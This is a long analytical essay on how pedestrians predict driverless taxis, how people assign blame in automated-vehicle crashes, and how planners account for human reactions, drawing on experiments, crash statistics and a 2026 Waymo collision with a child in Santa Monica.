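A pedestrian can usually guess whether a human driver has seen her, because she knows that darkness makes her hard to see and that a parked car may hide her. A driverless taxi's roof-mounted lidar doesn't need daylight and may detect her over the top of the parked car. If she assumes the taxi detects only what a driver would see, she will expect it to carry on when it is going to slow down. The woman with the mirror could make the opposite mistake. Her feet are in plain view, so she expects the taxi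 to stop, but its detector registers her too late. Both women know that the taxi is meant to avoid people, but they misjudge what it has detected because they can't tell this from its appearance.

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) used a humanoid robot to study the problem. In their videos, an experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the participants looked at before the robot pointed.

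When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old basket. They assumed that the robot, like a person, couldn't see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, 4 out of 10 expected it to point to the old basket, so people seemed unsure whether it could see what any human could. The numbers are small because most participants didn't look at either arm in time.

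The robot then behaved unexpectedly, pointing to the correct basket despite the opaque curtain in one version and to the wrong basket despite the transparent one in the other. Participants predicted its choice correctly 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second and around 70% after that. Participants may have worked out what the robot could see, or they may only have noticed that it was always right or always wrong.

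Giving people a sentence about what the robot could or couldn't see or hear helped less reliably. Their predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 44% for people who hadn't read one, but there were only 74 predictions in all, so the difference could be chance. The information clearly helped only when it said the robot could see through things people can't.

People who meet driverless taxis every day may also improve with practice, but a taxi is harder to learn from than the robot. The robot's pointing showed at once whether it had the right basket. When a taxi slows, a pedestrian can't tell whether it has detected her, a cyclist behind her or a shadow. Another company's taxi may have different sensors, and a software update can change what a familiar one detects. Thellman and Ziemke expect their results to apply broadly to other robots, but they used only one model, which had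 a head and arms. People might be less quick to assume that a car has human senses.

### Blame when a human and a machine both fail

Experiments on blame usually describe a crash in a few sentences and ask people to rate everyone involved. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the backup does nothing.

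In the first of their studies, 786 people in the United States rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the two ratings because they followed the same pattern. When only the backup made a mistake, it scored between 81 and 87, whether it was a human or a machine. When both failed, the results were different:

| Main driver | Backup | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup |
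|---|---|---|---|
| human | human | 74 | 74 |
| human | machine | 78 | 53 |
| machine | human | 57 | 73 |
| machine | machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human, though it had done exactly the same thing as in the last row. Their rating of the human hardly depended on who the partner was. Lower expectations of the machine don't seem to explain the difference, since people rated it and the human as equally competent.

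People may also hold drivers who use driver assistance (the third row) to a standard that they can't meet. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), people blame these drivers even for crashes that they couldn't reasonably have avoided. Drivers find it hard to stay alert, and those who lose track of the road need time to recover, which they may not have if the system fails suddenly.

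Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car were at fault. The Miami jury in the Benavides case blamed the driver more than Tesla, but its punitive award against the company does not seem lenient. Those jurors had heard arguments about Tesla's warnings and design choices, whereas the people in the experiment had read a short story.

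### Blame when the machine drives alone

A second study by Awad and colleagues, with 779 people, included cars that had only one driver. When that driver failed to steer away from a pedestrian, human and machine drivers both scored 76. The person riding in the fully automated car, who had no part in the driving, scored 33. That is less than half the machine's score, but it suggests that some people would blame a taxi passenger for a crash she could not have prevented.

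By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that participants overall blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same mistake. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, participants read about crashes caused by one or the other. The situations were either simple, complex, with more for the driver to deal with at once, or novel, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

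The extra blame was small, and the situation mattered much more. In the second study, the average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People made no extra allowance for a machine in novel situations, even though these are hard for software. They also rated a mistake as slightly more likely when a machine was driving, so the extra blame did not come from thinking the machine was the better driver and had less excuse. Franklin and colleagues think people may simply hold machines to a higher standard, but they had no data to confirm this.

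The results conflict partly because some experiments put a human in the car with the machine. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people sometimes blame humans more than self-driving cars, for instance when a driver oversees the car or operates it jointly. That fits the experiments with a backup driver, but it doesn't explain why a machine driving alone got the same blame as a human in one set of experiments and more in the other. The stories used in the experiments may explain this difference. The mistake in the earlier experiment was simple, and the second study by Franklin and colleagues was inconclusive about whether people blamed the machine more in simple situations. Both results would make sense if people blamed machines more than humans mainly in difficult situations.

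Results about mistakes may not carry over to dilemmas, in which every option hurts someone. In a third study by Awad and colleagues, with 973 people, the car could hit either one pedestrian or five. When a human and a machine shared control, blame no longer depended on which driver was the human and which was the machine. Researchers still use such dilemmas. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) includes one in which a car, rammed from behind on a cliff road, can either hit two pedestrians or go over the edge with its driver. Cases like this can show what people think a driving system is permitted to do, but the mirror crash raises a different question because the system failed to register someone it should have avoided.

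Some people think that blaming a car makes no sense. In *‘That’s just weird’* (2025), a set of interviews with experts on automated vehicles, one participant said that people look for someone to blame, but that a car can't be blamed because it is just a machine. The participant thought this might make a death easier for the family to accept, because there would be no "face to blame". In describing the retribution gap, Danaher assumes nearly the opposite, that people who can't find a culprit will keep looking for one. An expert's guess about how families feel is not strong evidence for either view.

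### Belief, convenience or figure of speech

Someone who says that a taxi "wanted" to let a man cross might believe that the taxi has wants. She might have no opinion about that and use the word because it helps her predict what the taxi will do. Or she might be speaking figuratively, as people do when they complain that a laptop won't talk to the printer. Gyevnar and colleagues, who give the laptop example, accept that their participants may not have attributed minds to cars at all.

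The intentionality ratings don't separate these possibilities either. Petrovych and colleagues asked participants how intentional "the car's behaviour" was, even when a person was driving. A participant could give the driverless car a high score because she thought its engineers intended it to behave that way.

People's predictions about a driverless car would show how they think of it better than their choice of words does. Someone who says that her laptop refuses to print doesn't expect it to find a new way of refusing when she changes the cable. But if she thinks of reaching the hotel as a driverless taxi's goal, she should expect it to take another street when the usual one is closed. An experiment could ask people to describe a car and bet on what it will do when something like a street closure gets in its way. Comparing the bets with the descriptions would help identify figures of speech.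 It couldn't show whether people believe the car has goals or just find it convenient to treat it that way, since both lead to the same bets.

Blame is just as ambiguous. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who blame the machine might think it deserves some kind of punishment, or might be blaming the company behind it. They might also mean only that the machine caused the harm, as when we say that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes. People treat the car as something like a moral agent only if they think it deserves punishment. The ratings were similar whether the question named the car or the company, which gives some support to the idea that people are blaming the company.

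Even if everyone in these studies sincerely believed that the car had goals, they could all be wrong. Nyholm's argument depends on how the car works, which a survey of pedestrians can't establish. Dennett's view depends on whether predictions from the intentional stance succeed, not on how many people make them.

People can also predict a robot's behavior correctly while misunderstanding its cause. The humanoid robot in the videos had no working vision, so the researchers must have arranged where it pointed. Yet most predictions about it were correct after a few trials, and it would have been natural to explain its pointing by what it could see. Pettit would call the robot a puppet, but nobody could have discovered that by watching the videos.

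## How cars and people on foot predict each other

People on the pavement try to predict what a driverless taxi will do while its software predicts what they will do. The two predictions depend on each other. If the taxi slows for a man at the kerb, he may take that as a sign that he can cross. If he steps back, the taxi can speed up again. To predict his next step, the software has to allow for what he expects the taxi to do.

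### Why a careful car can get stuck

The simplest way to plan around people is to predict where each of them will walk as if the car weren't there, and then keep out of those places. Suppose a taxi wants to turn across a crosswalk where people are walking in single file, 5 metres apart, and it needs a gap of 3 metres. The software's estimate of each person's speed may be wrong by half a metre per second either way. One second from now, each person could be anywhere in a stretch 1 metre long, which leaves 4 metres clear between neighbours. Two seconds from now, 3 metres are clear, which is just enough. If the taxi needs three seconds to reach the crosswalk, every path looks blocked, and it waits. (The numbers are invented.)

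Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause analysed in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause as an "uncertainty explosion", in which the robot's cautious predictions about everyone nearby combine to rule out every movement it could make.

Better prediction would help the taxi in this example, because wide enough gaps exist. But if people are walking 2.5 metres apart, there is no 3-metre gap, and the taxi will wait even if it predicts every step perfectly. A human driver would creep forward until somebody slowed down to let her through. According to *Frozone* (2020), the earliest work on freezing concluded that a robot can escape the problem only if it accounts for people adjusting their paths to it, as it adjusts its path to them.

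### Planning around people's reactions

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied this idea to traffic. Their planner considers each action the car could take, predicts how a nearby human driver would respond, and picks the action that works out best given that response:

choose u_R to maximise R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

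Here x is the current situation, u_R is the car's action and R_R is the car's reward. The human's predicted response, u_H*, is the action that would best serve her own goals, as described by a second reward function, R_H. Because u_H* depends on u_R, the planner accounts for how she would react to the car. A planner that first predicted her path and then avoided it would not.

People don't always do what is best for them, so Sadigh and colleagues also describe a version in which a response that is better for the human is more likely but not certain. The probability of each response is proportional to exp(R_H). Suppose a taxi wants to merge ahead of another car. While the taxi stays in its lane, the other driver's reward is 0 for keeping her speed and −1 for braking, so the chance that she brakes is about 27%. If the taxi starts to edge across, keeping her speed becomes dangerous and its reward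 falls to −4, which raises the chance that she brakes to 95%. These rewards are invented too, but they show why edging across can be a sensible plan and why the taxi must be able to pull back, since about one driver in 20 won't brake.

The planner had the car block two lanes to get human drivers to move to a third, and back up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. These movements came out of the planner's calculations, without anyone programming them as signals, and a user study suggested that they could influence human drivers as intended. A later version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, says that treating human-driven cars as moving obstacles is physically safe but makes a car drive defensively and in ways that other people find hard to understand or predict.

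These studies concerned drivers. A pedestrian will probably also pause for a taxi that creeps forward, but only if she notices it. If one person in 50 is looking at a phone, a taxi that relies on everyone to react will drive into the path of somebody who doesn't. The taxi can still creep forward safely if it goes slowly enough to stop for that person.

Some driving software already takes the car's effect on others into account. Waymo's cars passed school buses partly because they wrongly predicted that they themselves were in the way. The Gigaflow network was trained to drive among simulated road users that responded to it, so it could learn how they react without a separate model of them. Neither example shows how Waymo's cars predict a pedestrian's response, and a network trained on quick reactions in simulation might drive as if people on a street will react just as quickly.

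### Crosswalk chicken

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) looks at the same encounter from the pedestrian's side. He treats it as a game of chicken, in which each party would rather go first but both do badly if neither gives way.

Suppose that crossing now, instead of waiting, is worth 1 to a pedestrian, and that being hit costs her 100. If q is the chance that the car fails to yield, stepping out is worth:

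1 − 100q

With a human driver who might be distracted, q could be 0.05. Stepping out is then worth −4, and she waits. With a reliably cautious driverless taxi, q might be 0.001, which makes stepping out worth 0.9, and she goes. She should change her mind when q falls below 1%. (A real pedestrian would count being hit as far worse than 100 short waits, which lowers the threshold but doesn't change the argument.)

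In Millard-Ball's model, too, the pedestrian yields to a conventional car but asserts her right to cross in front of a self-driving one. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* explains that she knows the self-driving car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, adds that pedestrians can also expect caution because companies that accept liability for collisions will want cars that avoid all contact with people on foot.

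In Sadigh's planner, the car moves first and the human responds. Millard-Ball's pedestrian moves first instead, because she can step out knowing what the taxi will do. Millard-Ball expects this to slow self-driving cars in cities and thinks it might hold back their adoption, but he also thinks it could make neighbourhoods better for walking. Whether the pedestrian is exploiting the taxi or just crossing the road therefore depends partly on who we think should have priority there.

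The argument is weaker on a street with several lanes and mixed traffic. If a taxi with a q of 0.001 is in the near lane and a human driver with a q of 0.05 is in the far lane, crossing both lanes is worth about −4.1, so the taxi's caution hardly helps the pedestrian. The Cruise crash began when a human driver hit a woman who had passed safely in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane.

The value of q also depends on how much room the taxi has to stop. At 25 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 9 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If someone steps out 5 metres ahead, q is close to 1 however cautious the software is. So the model predicts that people will step out more readily only when the taxi has room to stop.

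Many people also feel awkward about making a stranger brake, and may prefer to wait a few seconds to avoid that feeling. They would presumably feel less awkward if the taxi were visibly empty and nobody was being delayed.

Researchers could test the model by comparing how often people at one crosswalk step out in front of driverless taxis and in front of human-driven cars at the same distance and speed. They would also need to know whether the pedestrians had noticed which cars were driverless.

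### What a more assertive car changes

If a taxi failed to yield 2% of the time, stepping out would be worth −1, and pedestrians would wait. No company could defend hitting people that often to keep its taxis moving. But pedestrians act on the q they expect, which can differ from the true value. A taxi that approached faster and braked later might get people to wait even if it were designed to always stop.

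This bluff has two drawbacks. People who cross the same road every day may notice that the taxi always stops and lower their estimate of q again. Braking later also raises the true q, because it leaves less room for error when the detector is slow or the road is wet.

A company could instead reduce what a pedestrian gains by stepping out. If taxis reliably let waiting people cross within a couple of seconds, stepping out early might be worth only 0.05 to her. At a q of 0.001 the sum is then 0.05 − 0.1, or −0.05, so she waits. Yielding promptly can therefore make a taxi less exploitable without frightening anyone.

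### The child in Santa Monica

None of this describes a child who runs into the road without looking. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, walked round its front and ran across the road through the space behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight, when she had almost got past it. She had minor injuries.

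According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. The Robot Report called this comparison difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

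If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted very well. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner accounts for the difference between 6 and 14 miles an hour. But the human driver in the comparison was presumably also going 17 miles an hour. On the same assumptions, an attentive driver who had already slowed to 10 miles an hour because of the children would have stopped in time.

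The Waymo car might also have avoided hitting her if it had been going slightly slower. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. The Waymo car braked from 17 miles per hour to 6 or less before it hit her, so the square of its speed fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car going 15 miles per hour that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of her. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25, but a school zone with a limit of 15 had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

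The car couldn't detect the girl while another vehicle hid her, so it could have slowed earlier only by treating a hidden child as a real possibility. Driving past 50 metres of queuing cars at 15 miles an hour instead of 17 takes 0.9 seconds longer. Under the earlier cost function, which counts a collision as 1,000 seconds of delay, the lower speed is worthwhile if it prevents more than one collision in about 1,100 such trips. With a realistic weight on hitting a child, it would be worthwhile even if it prevented collisions much less often.

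US regulators are asking about this kind of foresight. Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including their speed, and what the car did after the impact. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol also met Waymo and reviewed the collision, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash when it released its preliminary account in March.

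Blad reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had already proposed a blunter remedy after the school bus violations, asking Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving. The cars would then not have to predict what children will do at the times when that is hardest.

### What the injury figures measure

One collision reveals little about how often driverless taxis hurt pedestrians. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that treats pedestrians separately is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports companies must file with NHTSA, and the human rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. The study, by Waymo's own researchers, found a statistically significant reduction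 in crashes that injured pedestrians, which Waymo (2025) put at 92%.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, and the collision in Santa Monica should be one of them. At the human rate there would have been 93, so the reduction is 93%. Seven is a small number, but even if chance had favoured Waymo, the true reduction would probably be at least 84%. (This treats the human figure as exact.)

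The human figure is an estimate. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human figure would be about 63 instead of 93, and the reduction would still be 89%. A harder problem is that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit the cities where Waymo operates, as the company acknowledges.

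Outside researchers also found that Waymo's cars crash less often, though the differences were smaller. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower overall, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. These figures cover all such crashes, not just those that injured pedestrians, so they are not a direct check on the 93% figure.

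*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than their rates, so its method works even for companies that don't publish their mileage. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of all crashes shrinks. By Waymo's figures, pedestrian crashes make up about 9% of injury crashes for human drivers and 4% for Waymo. But the pedestrian share would also shrink if a company had more crashes of other kinds, so the method can't show on its own that pedestrians are safer.

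The low injury rate is good evidence that Waymo's cars usually avoid hitting people, however they do it, but it is much weaker evidence for or against Millard-Ball's prediction. If pedestrians stepped out in front of the taxis twice as often as in front of other cars, and the taxis nearly always stopped, the injury rate would still be low. It would also be low if pedestrians were wary of the taxis and kept away from them.

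### Showing what the car intends

A human driver can wave someone across. Engineers could give a driverless taxi an external signal, such as a lamp that lights when it is going to yield, but people can already infer something from how the taxi moves. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is a 10% chance that an approaching taxi has not detected her. A taxi that has detected her slows 95% of the time, while one that hasn't slows only 10% of the time, for some other reason. Once she sees it slow, the chance that it hasn't detected her drops to about 1.2%. If a taxi that hasn't detected her will hit her, stepping out is now worth −0.2 in the crossing game, so she should still wait.

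Suppose the taxi also has a lamp that, when the taxi is slowing, lights 95% of the time if the taxi has detected her and 2% of the time if it hasn't. If the lamp lights as the taxi slows, the chance that the taxi hasn't detected her falls to about 1 in 4,000, and stepping out is worth almost 1.

This works only if the lamp lights specifically when the taxi is yielding to her. If it lights whenever the taxi yields to anybody, a cyclist on the other side could cause both the slowing and the light. The lamp then adds almost nothing to what she already knew, but she may think the taxi is yielding to her. The woman with the mirror would be in particular danger, because the taxi might light its lamp for the person walking in front of her without having detected her.

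A fair trial of external signals should therefore include pedestrians the car fails to detect. If it measured only how quickly people cross when the signal is correct, a signal that made them overconfident could look like a success. The trial should also compare the lamp with clearer driving, such as braking earlier and more visibly. Sadigh's car influenced people at a junction by backing up slightly, which required no lamp or instructions.

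### When predicting by goals works, and when it misleads

Someone on foot can usually predict a taxi better from its goals than from its mechanism, for the reasons Dennett gave for taking the intentional stance. Goals can also be a better guide to what a pedestrian will do than movements are. Before the girl in Santa Monica ran into the road, she got out on the far side of a car and walked towards its front. The software could have predicted very little from those movements, even if it had been able to detect her. But a child who gets out of a car across the road from her school at half past eight probably wants to reach the school.

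Predictions based on a car's goals fail when the car is wrong about what is in front of it or underneath it. In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a well-known neighbourhood cat called KitKat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the cat had lingered under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside it, trying to lure the cat out, before the car pulled away. A bystander who reasoned that the car wouldn't want to crush an animal and could tell that something was wrong would have expected it to wait. A bystander who wondered whether its sensors could detect anything under the chassis would have been more worried. The video doesn't show whether the car missed the cat entirely or detected something and ignored it.

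People who work on closed roads face a similar risk. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported in June that Waymo had issued a recall after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A worker behind the barrier might assume that a law-abiding car won't enter, but that prediction is reasonable only if the car recognises the closure, and relying on it otherwise is dangerous. It is safer to think about the mechanism and ask whether cones and a sign in this arrangement resemble anything the car has learned to recognise.

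A pedestrian can look for signs that a self-driving taxi has detected her, such as the taxi slowing when nobody else is near. Even a complete stop isn't conclusive. In Austin, a Waymo car stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.
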